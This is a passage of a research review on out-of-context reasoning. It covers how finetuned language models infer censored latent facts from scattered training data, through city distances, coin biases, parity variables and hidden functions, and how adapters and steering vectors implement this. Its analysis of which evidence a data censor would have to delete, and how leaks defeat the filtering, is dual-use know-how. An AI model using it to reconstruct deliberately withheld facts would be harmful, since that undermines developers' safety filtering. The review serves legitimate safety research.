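The overshoot changes how to interpret answers to the questions about size. A model that predicts heads 82% of the time is being consistent when it rates 80 heads in 100 flips as more likely than 70. A model that predicts heads 97% of the time should favor 80 even more strongly, as the researchers found. The Python question penalizes the overshoot even more, because answers of 0.82 and 0.97 both miss the true bias by more than 0.1. A model that output exactly the probability it had learned would therefore fail on every biased coin.

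The researchers therefore rescored the answers using the learned probabilities as targets. On the Python question, GPT-4's score rose and GPT-3.5's fell, while scores on the choice between 70 and 80 did not change. They call these results inconclusive. The results could mean that GPT-4 can report roughly what it predicts and GPT-3.5 cannot, but a bias toward the larger number would also explain why every model chose 80.

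### Eight unknowns and their sums

In Parity Learning, the latent fact is the values of eight variables with random names such as HKDHS. Four of the variables are 1 and four are 0. Each of the 32,000 training examples is a short Python program that adds four, five or six of the variables and prints the parity of the sum, 1 if it is odd and 0 if it is even. The programs import the variables from a module called "constants" and never show their values. The system prompt contains only instructions to behave like a Python interpreter and to answer ordinary questions normally.

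Parity is easiest to handle in arithmetic modulo 2, where one keeps only the remainder after dividing by 2. There 1 + 1 = 0, so anything added to itself disappears. Take a smaller case with five unknowns and these sums:

- *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* = 1
- *a* + *b* + *c* + *e* = 0
- *a* + *b* + *d* + *e* = 0
- *a* + *c* + *d* + *e* = 1
- *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* + *e* = 1

Adding the first equation to the last cancels *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, which each occur twice, and leaves *e* = 1 + 1 = 0. Adding the second to the last gives *d* = 1, adding the third gives *c* = 1, and adding the fourth gives *b* = 0. Substituting these values into the last equation gives *a* = 1.

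Without the five-term sum, the problem has no unique solution, because changing every 0 to 1 and every 1 to 0 leaves all four of the four-term sums the same modulo 2. For example, (*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*) = (1, 0, 1, 1, 0) and its complement, (0, 1, 0, 0, 1), give the same four results. Swapping a value adds 1 to it modulo 2, so a sum of *k* terms changes by *k* modulo 2, which flips its parity only when *k* is odd.

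The same holds for the eight variables in the experiment. The four-term and six-term sums provide at most seven independent equations for eight unknowns, and they always leave two candidates, the true assignment and its complement. Knowing that four of the values are 1 would not help, since that is also true of the complement. Only the five-term sums, about a third of the dataset, can distinguish the two.

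Unlike the distances to City 50337, a censor could block this evidence, by deleting every five-term sum. Even a perfect reasoner could not then work out the values from the roughly 21,000 examples left. But those examples would still show which variables are equal, so a single value leaked from elsewhere would reveal the other seven.

Taken alone, most examples give no information about any one variable. A sum of four different variables cuts the 256 possible assignments to 128, but each variable is 1 in exactly half of those. Some examples do reveal a variable's value, because the researchers drew variables with replacement and the same one can appear several times in a sum. In about 18% of five-term sums, roughly 1,900 examples in the whole dataset, everything cancels except one variable, and the output is its value. Each of these examples reveals only one of the eight values, but they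 probably make the task easier than the textbook version of the problem.

The textbook version is notoriously hard to learn, although the equations are easy to solve by hand. Training works in small steps that each have to improve the model's predictions slightly, but slightly more accurate guesses at the individual values barely improve predictions of their parity. If a model has an independent 80% chance of getting each of five variables right, it gets their parity right with probability (1 + 0.6⁵)/2, or 54%. To get the parity right 80% of the time, it would need about 95% accuracy on each variable.

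### What the models did with the hidden values

A model could do well on the training task without inferring the variables' values. There are only 2,838 ways to choose four, five or six variables from eight, ignoring order and allowing repeats, and the dataset has 32,000 examples. Most combinations in a fresh test set would have occurred in training, so a model might have memorized their parities. This is why the other tests matter. In the examples below, TXJDT is 1 and ZAQMU is 0.

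| Test | Example | Right answer | Solved examples in the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print | Give the value of TXJDT | 1 | No |
| Mixed sum | Parity of TXJDT + 0 + 0 | 1 | No |
| Equality | Is TXJDT equal to ZAQMU? | False | No |
| String | Put TXJDT after "num_" | num_1 | Yes |
| Division | TXJDT / 3 | 0.333… | Yes |
| Control | Print "Song" if TXJDT is 1, otherwise "Fox" | Song | Yes |
| Reversal | Name a variable whose value is 1 | TXJDT | Yes |

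When asked directly for a value, in Python or plain English, GPT-3.5 gave the correct one an average probability of 80%, compared with at most 50% for the shuffled baseline. The average is over ten finetuned models, each with new variable names. A model that was certain of 60% of the values and guessed the rest would also average 80%. GPT-3.5 also beat the baseline on the other tests, and GPT-4 did even better.

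The direct questions are more informative than the equality questions. A model that had settled on the complement of the true values would get every direct question wrong but every equality question right, because swapping all the values does not change which ones match. To reach 80% on the direct questions, the models must have used the five-term sums.

In four of the tests, the researchers showed the model several solved examples of the same kind before the real question, using other variables whose values the prompt stated. They added these examples because finetuning on only zeros and ones had made the models worse at producing anything else. The examples show what sort of answer to give but contain no information about the eight hidden values, so a right answer is still out-of-context reasoning. However, a model that needs such examples is less likely to use what it has inferred when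 the prompt isn't designed to elicit it.

Even so, the finetuned models often gave answers of the wrong type, such as a number instead of "True" or "False". A model can therefore score below 50% even when it has learned the values. For their overall comparisons, the researchers rescaled the probabilities so that the valid answers added up to 100%. A rescaled score shows which valid answer the model favors, but not how often it gives a valid answer.

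The researchers also repeated Parity Learning on Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They finetuned each model on 384,000 examples, 12 times as many as the GPT models had. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. Both versions beat the baseline. Since the researchers ran this finetuning themselves, nothing hidden in OpenAI's service can explain the result. They did not run Coins on Llama, although doing so might have settled one of the questions about the overshoot.

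The smaller Llama did better than the larger one at stating the values, but the larger did better on the string and control tests, which require the model to use a value.

### Does a larger model infer more?

GPT-4 scored higher on average than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both models. On Locations, this could be because GPT-4 learned the training data better, since its distance predictions were more accurate. On Coins, Parity Learning and Mixture of Functions, it fitted the training task no better than GPT-3.5, so its advantage was in using what it had learned to answer questions in a different form. The researchers think that part of the gap on Coins reflects better general reasoning, which is plausible for a question about how much to bet.

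If anything, the comparison was slightly unfair to GPT-4. The researchers chose the finetuning settings in trials on GPT-3.5 alone, and they finetuned fewer copies of GPT-4 to save money.

These results don't establish that inductive OOCR improves with size. Any two models' scores will differ in one direction or the other, and these two models may also differ in architecture, pretraining data and OpenAI's finetuning method, any of which could explain the gap. A proper test would compare several sizes from one family, all trained in the same way. The two Llama models come closest to this, and the larger one scored higher on some tests and lower on others.

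Evans's March 2026 reading list has only three later papers under inductive OOCR. One of them, *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeats Locations and Functions on a single model, and the other two are about behaviour that models learn in finetuning. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Coins or Parity Learning on a model released in 2025 or 2026.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) ran the closest comparable experiment, reported in *Self-Interpretability*, on GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chooses between two options of one kind, such as condos, using five hidden numbers that set how much each feature matters. The models trained on 50 choices per character and never saw the numbers. One choice, like one coin flip, reveals very little. Only the whole set shows, for instance, that Macbeth cares more about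 ceiling height than floor area.

Plunkett and colleagues compared the models' reports with what the models had actually learned, doing from the start what the coin researchers had tried only afterwards. They estimated the learned numbers from each model's new choices and separately asked the model to state them. The correlation between the estimated and stated numbers was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for the same models without finetuning. The margins of error for the finetuned models overlap almost entirely, so the larger model had no clear advantage here. Both models date from 2024, and two models from one developer are again too few to show a trend.

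## Functions inferred from inputs and outputs

In the Functions task of *Connecting the Dots*, the researchers gave random six-letter names to 19 arithmetic functions and trained GPT-3.5 to predict their outputs for given whole numbers. They then asked the model what the functions were. This task has endless possible answers, whereas a hidden city is one of the places the model has already read about and a hidden bit is either 0 or 1.

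### The training data

A typical training example is a short Python program:

```
from functions import kwoats, adarnq
out = kwoats(-75)
print(out)
```

The model has to reply with −19. Infinitely many rules would give this answer. For example, kwoats might add 56, or divide by 4 and round down, since −75/4 is −18.75. A second example, in which kwoats turns 40 into 10, would rule out adding 56. Of the 19 functions, only division by 4 turns −75 into −19. The program also imports adarnq but never uses it, so a name can appear in an example without affecting the output.

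The functions include x + 14, 3x, the remainder after division by 2, a test of whether x is at least 3, and the identity, which returns its input unchanged. They also include the affine functions 3x + 2 and −5x + 3, which multiply the input by one number and then add another.

The researchers finetuned ten copies of GPT-3.5 on 96,000 programs each, with inputs from −99 to 98. About half of the programs apply one function to one number, as above. The rest, which use only eight of the 19 functions, add a number to a function's output or combine two functions. The simple programs alone provide about 13 examples of each function with each input. A model could therefore do well in training by memorising 198 outputs for each function name, without finding a rule.

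### Writing the definition

In the most direct test, the researchers asked the model to give the definition of a function such as gtipfi as a lambda expression, Python's one-line way of writing a function. They ran the model's code and checked its outputs, so any equivalent expression counted as correct. They also used multiple-choice versions, with the options in Python or plain English.

GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple functions but did poorly on the affine ones. Treutlein and colleagues' forum post about the experiments does list one affine function, 3x + 2, among those the model could define. Too few examples can't explain the poor results, because 3x + 2 and −5x + 3 were both among the eight functions with extra training. The evidence wasn't hard to interpret either, since any two inputs with their outputs determine an affine function once one knows that it is affine.

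The results for similar functions differed widely. GPT-3.5 gave a correct definition of x − 1 about 65% of the time but showed no sign of success with x + 5. The researchers offer three possible reasons:

- GPT-3.5 often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3. It had apparently worked out that the function adds a small number but could not say which. The researchers don't know why this happened with x + 5 and not with x − 1, and mention pretraining data, the way text is split into tokens, and the other functions in the run as possible causes.
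- Some random names, such as those beginning with "py", led the model to misread the task.
- Results for single functions are noisy, and another set of runs might have come out differently.

Unlucky names are a poor explanation for this gap. Each of the ten runs had new names, so bad names should have affected x − 1 about as often as x + 5. Random variation between runs doesn't seem enough to explain it either. If each model had an even chance of learning to define x + 5, the chance of all ten failing would be about one in a thousand. But the ten runs used the same 19 functions, and something about that set could have made x + 5 harder to define in every run.

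Familiarity may also have mattered. The expression x − 1 is very common in computer code, while x + 5 is surely rarer than x + 1 or x + 2. GPT-3.5 may have answered with a similar but more familiar function, much as it answered Istanbul when the hidden city was Ankara. The experiment does not test this guess.

### What the large constants rule out

GPT-3.5 had presumably seen functions like x + 14 many times in pretraining, along with examples of their values. To test whether it relied on this, the researchers repeated the experiment with 20 functions that add or subtract a constant of up to 1,000, using inputs from −1,999 to 1,998. The models still did well, and could define and invert even x + 883.

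Pretraining text can hardly have contained many values of x + 883, so the model was probably not recalling that particular function. Memorising the finetuning data would not have worked well either. Each function had about 2,400 simple examples for nearly 4,000 possible inputs. For the six functions without extra training, more than half of the inputs never came up at all. (x + 883 was not one of the six, so it also appeared in many combined examples.)

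This version is easier than the original in one way, though. Every function has the form x + *c*, so a model that has learned this needs only one example to find *c*. If 100 becomes 983, then *c* is 883. The control is good evidence that GPT-3.5 could handle unfamiliar functions, but weaker evidence that it could combine many documents that each reveal little.

### Types, sums and compositions

Other tests require the model to use what it has learned about a function. In one, the model must say whether the function's output is a whole number, a decimal or a truth value. GPT-3.5 was usually right, but this doesn't take much understanding. If only "True" and "False" followed a function's name in training, the model could pick the right type by association.

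Combining two functions is a harder test. The researchers used only functions without the extra training and kept the inputs between −15 and 14 so that the numbers stayed small. The baseline was how often the model's output happened to match the right answer for some other input. GPT-3.5 beat this baseline by 20 percentage points when adding or subtracting the outputs of two functions, but by only 6 points when composing them, which means feeding the output of one function into the other.

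Composition is probably harder because its steps must happen in order. A model can work out *f*(5) and *g*(8) at the same time and add them, but to find *g*(*f*(5)) it must work out *f*(5) before it can apply *g*, and fit both steps into a single forward pass. Some of the difficulty must also come from retrieving functions stored in the weights, because GPT-3.5 did better at composition when the examples were in its prompt, even though it still had to answer without chain of thought.

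These scores come from a 2023 model. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* describes Ryan Greenblatt's recent posts on multi-step reasoning inside the model as "a notable update on past work" in its reading list, so the 6 points are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Running a function backwards

In the inversion test, the researchers give the model an output, such as qwyxbb(*n*) = −76, and ask for a possible value of *n*. Here qwyxbb(*x*) = *x* − 1, so the answer is −75. The finetuned models could do this even though all their training examples went from input to output.

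Language models often cannot make this kind of inference. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, finetuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They wrote 30 paraphrases of each fact but always kept the name and the description in the same order.

| Order in training | Test in the same order | Test in the reverse order |
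|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the training facts put the name first, a model given the description did not even assign the right name a higher probability than a random one. Using larger models, a larger dataset, or extra facts that appeared in both orders did not help. Models can easily reverse a fact given in the prompt, so the failure, which Berglund and colleagues call the reversal curse, affects only what a model has learned in training.

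Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) write in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, the tendency of a few items to make up most of a text while the rest are rare, because a fact that people seldom mention may never appear in both orders. As a remedy, they also trained models on reversed copies of the text, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact.

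"A is B" describes such facts only loosely. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) gives a more careful definition, in which a model is trained on a relation from A to B and tested on the inverse relation from B to A. By this definition, inverting a function is also a reversal, because the trained relation is "becomes, under qwyxbb" and the model is tested on which number becomes −76. This leaves open why models succeed at inverting functions.

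*Connecting the Dots* suggests that models can invert the functions but not reverse the facts about celebrities because the functions are simple rules, whereas the facts are arbitrary, and because the model already knows from pretraining how to invert a function. In the celebrity experiment, names and descriptions were paired at random, as *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains. Nothing about a film would help anyone work out that its director is Daphne Barrington, so a model that has stored the fact in one direction can't infer it in the other. A model that has learned that qwyxbb subtracts 1 can find the input that gives −76 by adding 1, without having stored anything in the reverse direction.

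Later work on the reversal curse makes this explanation more convincing. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared training methods that reduce the curse and found that a model can retrieve the first item of a fact from the second only if training has made it predict the first item. Even then, the model seems to store the two directions as separate entries. In the Functions task, finetuning trained the model to predict only its own replies, not the inputs, which were in the user's message. If it had merely memorised pairs of numbers, it should have failed in reverse as badly as GPT-3 did with the celebrities. Its success is some of the best evidence that it had learned rules.

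Success on a few of the functions doesn't show that a model can invert them. The identity and −x are their own inverses, so a model could answer by applying them forwards. For the remainder after division by 2, half of all whole numbers are correct answers, so a model could guess. The function x + 883 is a better test because each output has only one correct input, and applying the function forwards gives an answer that is off by 1,766.

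The models could also go from a function to its name. When asked which of five names stands for x + 5, they chose the right one more often than the baseline. This looks more like the celebrity test, except that the question lists all five names, so the model can go from each name to its function, the direction it was trained in, and pick the match.

Whether a model can use an inferred censored fact in both directions may depend on whether the fact follows from a rule. A model that infers how temperature affects a reaction could use the rule in either direction. If it infers an arbitrary link, such as which of several similar strains has a certain property, it may be able to answer a question about the strain but fail to name the strain when asked about the property.

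### Two functions and no name

In Locations, Coins, Parity Learning and Functions, every latent fact has a name. The name gives the model something to attach its conclusion to and indicates that there is something to infer. Real evidence for a censored fact may not include a name, particularly if the developer has deleted the obvious one.

The researchers designed Mixture of Functions to test whether models could infer functions that the training data doesn't name. For each run, they chose two of five functions: x + 5, x − 1, 3x, x/2 rounded down, and the remainder after division by 2. Each of the 6,000 training documents starts with an instruction, such as to compute the output for the given input, followed by three inputs for which the model has to give the outputs. All three outputs come from the same function, which the researchers picked at random from the two. No document names the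 function or mentions that there are two.

Half of the documents label the numbers "x =" and "y =", and half give only the numbers. The researchers varied this so they could question the model without the labels, in case it had stored its knowledge of the functions in those tokens.

A model can't know which function applies when it sees the first input, so the best it can do is give each of the two possible outputs a probability of 50%. After seeing the first answer, it can usually tell which function applies. The finetuned models learned this behaviour almost perfectly.

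A single document here gives much more information than one in the Functions task. If 76 becomes 75, 45 becomes 44 and −19 becomes −20, the function is plainly x − 1. But no single document shows which two functions make up the pair, so the model has to infer this from the functions that recur across many documents.

The researchers then listed all five functions and asked the model to choose every one that could have produced the outputs. An answer counted as correct only if it contained exactly the two right functions. Picking two at random would be correct one time in ten. In other questions, the researchers asked for the number of functions or the largest possible output for a given input. For example, if the functions are x + 5 and x/2 rounded down, an input of 19 can give 24 or 9, so the largest output is 24.

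Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat the baselines but did poorly in absolute terms. The researchers inserted a prompt in the training format, with its answers blanked out, before most of the questions, because this improved the results.

A name is evidently not essential. It is harder to say how much a name helps, because this task also differs from Functions in that the model has to find two functions instead of one and gets no credit for finding only one. Training a model on a single unnamed function would be a fairer comparison. The training format may also have served as a kind of name. Every document began with one of four similar instructions, and the researchers concede that the model probably tied what it learned to them. In pretraining, evidence for a censored fact would come in many formats and share no common phrase.

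### How surprising is it that models can do this?

The models were trained only to produce numbers, but afterwards they could write definitions of the functions. In the interview *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Evans recalls asking various alignment researchers in advance whether such experiments would work. They said most would not. The poll was informal, and Evans says harder evidence would be better.

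Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in the comments on Treutlein and colleagues' post on LessWrong, an online forum, that the results are not surprising. Before finetuning, he wrote, the model can already represent a function such as x − 176, since anybody can type the expression into a prompt and get sensible answers about it. An invented name is at first very weakly associated with this function, as it is with countless other ideas. Each step of finetuning strengthens the connections that improve the model's predictions, until the name is strongly associated with x − 176. The model could already do the rest, including writing the definition. Byrnes also doubted that "reasoning" was the right word for this.

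The large constants show that the model need not have encountered a particular function before, but this doesn't answer Byrnes, who never said that it had. To use an example from the same comment, a model can represent "Gandalf as a Martian pirate" even if no such character appeared in its training data.

Another commenter accepted most of this account but still found the result alarming. If a model can use one inferred idea to build the next, it might accumulate many ideas that appear nowhere in its training data, and nobody would know what they were. The composition test comes closest to testing this worry, and GPT-3.5 barely passed it. The commenter also thought the model's ability to write the definition was a coincidence, since finetuning never required it. Byrnes disagreed, arguing that pretraining connects the idea of a function to its written form because the connection helps a model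 predict code and mathematics homework.

Evans replied in the interview that a result can be surprising even when it has a good explanation. A model that could take a certain route may not take it. Evans also pointed to the variety of functions the models learned, and to the mixtures.

The failures are harder for Byrnes's account to explain. If a name calls up one idea, and both the predictions and the definition come from that idea, a model that is good at one should be good at the other. When a commenter asked about this, one of the researchers compared the two across models and functions. Accuracy on definitions had a correlation of only about 0.16 with accuracy on inputs outside the training range, where memorised outputs are no help. The researcher also found that one model predicted the values of 1.75x accurately within the training range, but when asked for a definition it gave 2x,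 3.5x, 2.8x and 15.72x.

This doesn't refute Byrnes, because a model with the right idea can still make arithmetic mistakes, especially with larger numbers, and that would weaken the correlation. But the results for 1.75x and x + 5 suggest that a model can learn to predict a function's outputs without connecting the function's name to an idea it can put into words.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* provides some support for both sides. Its hypothesis, which is close to Byrnes's, is that finetuning steers the model towards a concept it already has. However, when Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on 3x + 2, the model could identify the function if they changed only a single early layer, but almost always failed if they changed all layers, probably because it had overfitted to the training examples. The model presumably had the necessary concept in both cases,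 but only the single-layer finetuning made use of it.

Byrnes's account implies that a model can infer any censored fact it is already able to represent. A dangerous fact may be just a new combination of familiar ideas, as x − 176 is, so censoring it may not stop a model from inferring it. A fact that required an entirely new concept would be safer. To test whether representing a function well helps a model infer it, Evans has proposed choosing a complicated function that a model represents badly, training the model until it handles the function well, and seeing whether it then becomes better at inferring such functions from examples. If it does, removing a whole subject from the training data could protect facts that a model could still infer if a developer deleted only the sentences that state them.

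## What finetuning changes inside the model

If Byrnes is right about the Functions task, finetuning connects an invented name to a concept the model already learned in pretraining. Researchers can check this on open models by reading their activations and changing their weights. His account also assumes that the model works out the latent fact during training rather than when someone asks about it.

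### During training or when asked

The main evidence for this assumption is still the 2024 comparison by Treutlein and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 training examples in its prompt than after finetuning. With the examples in its prompt, it essentially failed Locations, Coins and Parity Learning but still beat the baselines on the two function tasks.

The prompts contained enough evidence for GPT-3.5 to answer the questions it got wrong. The researchers chose examples relevant to each question, and 200 flips are far more than needed to tell which side a coin favours. Two hundred parity sums almost certainly determine all eight variables, and 200 distances place a city to within a few tens of kilometres. GPT-3.5 couldn't process this evidence in one forward pass, whereas finetuning spreads the same work over hundreds of weight updates.

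If a finetuned model made the inference only when asked, it would have to combine examples recalled from training, and recalled facts seem to be harder to combine than facts in the prompt. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented facts such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a town called Showing. Without chain of thought, Llama 3 8B could sometimes say where Russ's spouse was born when both facts were in the prompt, among facts about other people. When it had learned the two facts from separate finetuning documents, its accuracy was no better than chance. This makes it more likely that GPT-3.5 had inferred the city or the coin's bias before it was asked.

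The comparison is poor evidence that finetuning is the better way to learn, because the researchers chose the tasks to suit it and results depend heavily on the model. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues taught Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, new words for ways of answering, such as giving deliberately wrong answers. For Gemma, ten examples in the prompt worked far worse than training on 2,100, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did quite well with a similar prompt. According to a theorem in *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026), if all the data fit in the prompt and the model retains them, finetuning can add at most what the model failed to extract from the prompt. GPT-3.5's prompt held only part of the data, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but it suggests that finetuning's advantage should shrink as models get better at using long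 prompts.

### Comparisons that favour the prompt

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts either by finetuning it on a dataset or by putting the same dataset in the prompt. When the dataset was very large, they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt. They compared the probabilities the model gave to fixed answer options, so it couldn't write out any reasoning.

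The model almost always correctly reversed facts about the fictional celebrities from the reversal curse experiments when the facts were in the prompt, but almost always failed after finetuning. Prompting also worked much better on syllogisms about nonsense words, such as inferring that all troff are yomp because all glon are yomp and all troff are glon. Its advantage was smaller on a larger set of real facts about animals and objects, disguised with invented words. There the finetuned model could reverse some facts, perhaps because other training facts pointed to the same answer. Neither method worked well for categories with only one fact in the data.

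Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, found a similar gap with 75 invented news items. One item defines the "addiplication" of *x* and *y* as (*x* + *y*)·*y*, so the addiplication of 3 and 4 is 28. Qwen 2.5 models with at least 3 billion weights could usually answer questions about the news when it was in the prompt, but they did poorly after plain finetuning on it.

The most likely reason finetuning does so badly here and so well in *Connecting the Dots* is that the two kinds of experiment reward different things. In the later experiments, the training text states a fact and researchers test the model on an implication of it. Training only rewards the model for predicting the statement, which the implication doesn't help with. *Latent learning* (2025) describes this as a general weakness of learning in weights, which tends to miss information that is irrelevant to the present task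 but useful for a future one. In Locations, the latent fact does help with the training task. A model that places City 50337 at Paris predicts all its distances better, so training pushes the model towards the fact the researchers later ask about.

A test on artificial languages comes closer to induction. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, gave 18 open models up to 1,024 strings from a language without stating its grammar. They used the same strings for finetuning and in-context learning and the best settings for each, which many earlier comparisons had not done. They then checked whether a model gave grammatical strings a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. Finetuning did better on new strings from the same language, and the two methods tied on other languages. This fits the explanation above, since the grammar helps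 to predict the training strings. But the researchers never asked a model to state the grammar, which inductive OOCR also requires.

Both groups that found the gap also found a way to narrow it. Park and colleagues had the model write questions and answers about each news item with the item in its prompt, then finetuned the model on those questions and answers without the item. In the larger models, this brought accuracy on the mathematics and coding items close to what the models achieved with the item in the prompt. Paraphrasing the news helped much less. Worked questions about addiplication resemble the training data of the Functions task, so examples of a rule in use may teach a model more than a statement of the rule does.

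When Park and colleagues put the news item at the start of each question-and-answer document, the models learned almost nothing. They suggest that a model learns little from predicting an answer it can already find in the news item. If pretraining works the same way, a model learns less from a textbook's applications of a rule when the textbook states the rule first. A filter that deleted only the statement would then cause the model to learn more from the applications. No one has tested this on a filtered corpus, and a filter that removes whole documents would avoid the problem.

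### LoRA and steering vectors

Most researchers who look inside a finetuned model use LoRA, because it keeps the changes small and separate from the original weights. Take one layer that multiplies its input *x*, a list of *k* numbers, by a matrix *W* with *d* rows. Ordinary finetuning can change all *dk* entries of *W*. LoRA leaves them alone and adds the product of two thin matrices. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, write the layer's new output as

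*h* = (*W* + (α/*r*)*BA*)*x*.

Here *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and α sets the size of the change. Training adjusts only the *r*(*d* + *k*) entries of *A* and *B*, which together form an adapter of rank *r*.

The adapter adds (α/*r*)*BAx* to the output, where *x* depends on the text. When *r* = 1, *B* is a single column *b* and *A* is a single row *a*, so the adapter adds α(*a*·*x*)*b*. This vector always lies along *b*, and the text affects only its size and sign. An adapter of rank 64 can combine up to 64 independent directions, and the mixture can differ for each token.

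A steering vector is simpler. It changes the activation *h* to *h* + *cv*, where the vector *v* and the strength *c* are the same for every text. Researchers can calculate *v* by comparing the model's average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, or train it as they would train weights.

### One direction for every text

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* examines which of these an adapter learns in OOCR tasks. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B with rank-64 adapters, either in every layer or in a single one. They used Locations (with Tokyo as the hidden city), Functions (mainly with 3*x* + 2), and a task in which the model learns to prefer risky or safe options without being told which are which.

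To see what a single-layer adapter did, researchers compared the layer's output with and without it on the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 of a passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet before Trafalgar. They then calculated the cosine similarity of all 780 pairs of the 40 difference vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Nearly all the similarities were close to 1 in absolute value. The adapter could have used 64 directions but used practically one, both on the training example and on the unrelated passage about Nelson.

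The paper calls the addition a "constant steering vector", which is a slightly stronger claim than this measurement supports. Cosine similarity ignores length, and the absolute value ignores sign, so the amount added could still vary with the text. Wang and colleagues therefore extracted the shared direction, either by taking the first principal component of the difference vectors (the direction that best fits them) or by scaling the vectors to equal length and averaging them. They then removed the adapter and added the extracted vector at a fixed strength. On 3*x* + 2, this produced OOCR in early layers, but the results were worse and more erratic than with the adapter. Varying the amount probably helps, but OOCR can occur without it.

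They also trained steering vectors, starting from random vectors of length 1 and leaving the model's weights unchanged. For the risk task, they added the vector at the last token before the answer. For the cities and functions tasks, they added it only at the codename's tokens. These vectors did as well as the adapters or better.

| Task | Best single layer | Adapters in all layers |
|---|---|---|
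| Risky or safe choices | 22 | As good as the best single layer |
| The function 3*x* + 2 | 2 | Almost no OOCR |
| Tokyo | 15 | Almost no OOCR |

The best layer for the function fits Byrnes's account well. If the name acquires its meaning at layer 2, nearly the whole network can still calculate with it. Late layers gave low accuracy.

The failures in the last column, which probably come from overfitting, are harder to reconcile with this account. Gemma seems to have found the general solution only when the researchers' setup allowed few others. Their results show that a steering vector is enough for OOCR, but not that GPT-3.5 learned one, because OpenAI does not disclose how its service finetunes models. GPT-3.5 also learned five cities or 19 functions at once. A single vector added everywhere could not represent all of them, so the model would have needed a separate vector for each name.

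Bozoukov and colleagues extended the result to other models and to habits, such as writing insecure code. They used a rank-1 adapter in one layer, which can only add a single direction, so their test was whether the amount had to vary. On the code task, a model with the adapter correctly described its habit in 85% of its answers. The figure was 76% with a vector extracted from the adapter and 87% with a vector trained directly. A fixed amount was again nearly always enough.

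### Pointing a name at an existing concept

Wang and colleagues propose a "fuzzy hypothesis" that the model already represents the latent concept, and that circuits throughout the network use this representation for many purposes. Under this hypothesis, finetuning finds a vector that moves the activations towards the representation, and the existing circuits then use it. This would explain how a model trained only on distances from Tokyo can answer questions about Japan.

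The trained steering vectors are the best evidence for this. The model's weights were unchanged from pretraining, so whatever turned the vector into an answer about Japan must have been there already. The experiments with new words also support this. Hewitt and colleagues trained only each word's embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input, and never gave the model a definition, yet Gemma could describe what many of the words meant. When the researchers replaced the word in the prompt with a description, the answers moved on average 83% of the way from Gemma's normal behaviour to that of the training examples, compared with 92% for the word itself.

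Some descriptions were much worse. For a word that made Gemma overuse "like", the description achieved 32%, compared with 103% for the word itself. Gemma also listed "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced one-sentence answers. A person wouldn't guess that meaning, but asking Gemma for a "lack answer" cut the average length from 43 sentences to 16. Evidently, a vector can represent something the model uses consistently but can't describe in terms a person would understand.

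This may be why the vectors from the Gemma 3 12B study are hard to interpret. Comparing a vector with the model's vocabulary shows which words it makes more likely. The vector for safe choices favoured "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages, but also "clarinet". The vector for Tokyo favoured fragments such as "teger" and the word "engender", which have nothing to do with Tokyo.

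A more serious difficulty is that the learned vectors do not match the vectors that lead from the codename to the real name. One would expect them to match if finetuning points the codename at the concept. Wang and colleagues calculated the codename-to-name vector by averaging the activations for, say, "London" and subtracting those for "City 12345". This vector works in early layers, as expected, because adding it to the codename's activations gives almost exactly what the model would compute if the prompt said "London". But for the functions they checked, the trained vectors had very low similarity to the calculated ones. Vectors trained for the same function from different random starts were not very similar to each other either.

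Low similarity need not mean that the vectors point at different concepts. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain why. For small changes, the effect of a vector *v* on the model's output is approximately *Jv*, where the matrix *J* describes how the output responds to each activation. Large models usually have directions *v*₀ for which *Jv*₀ = 0, so that

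*J*(*v* + *v*₀) = *Jv* + *Jv*₀ = *Jv*.

Infinitely many vectors therefore have the same effect. Suppose that two training runs find the same useful part *s*, but each vector also contains an idle part *k* times as long as *s*, in a random direction. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so the cosine similarity of the two vectors is about

1/(1 + *k*²).

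With *k* = 3 it is only 0.1, although the vectors do exactly the same thing.

The training procedure probably left these idle parts in place. Each vector started out random, and to the extent that a direction has no effect on the output, the training loss does not change the vector along it. Weight decay, a common technique that steadily shrinks whatever training does not maintain, would have reduced the idle parts, but Wang and colleagues did not use it. How much this matters depends on how much the useful part grew during training.

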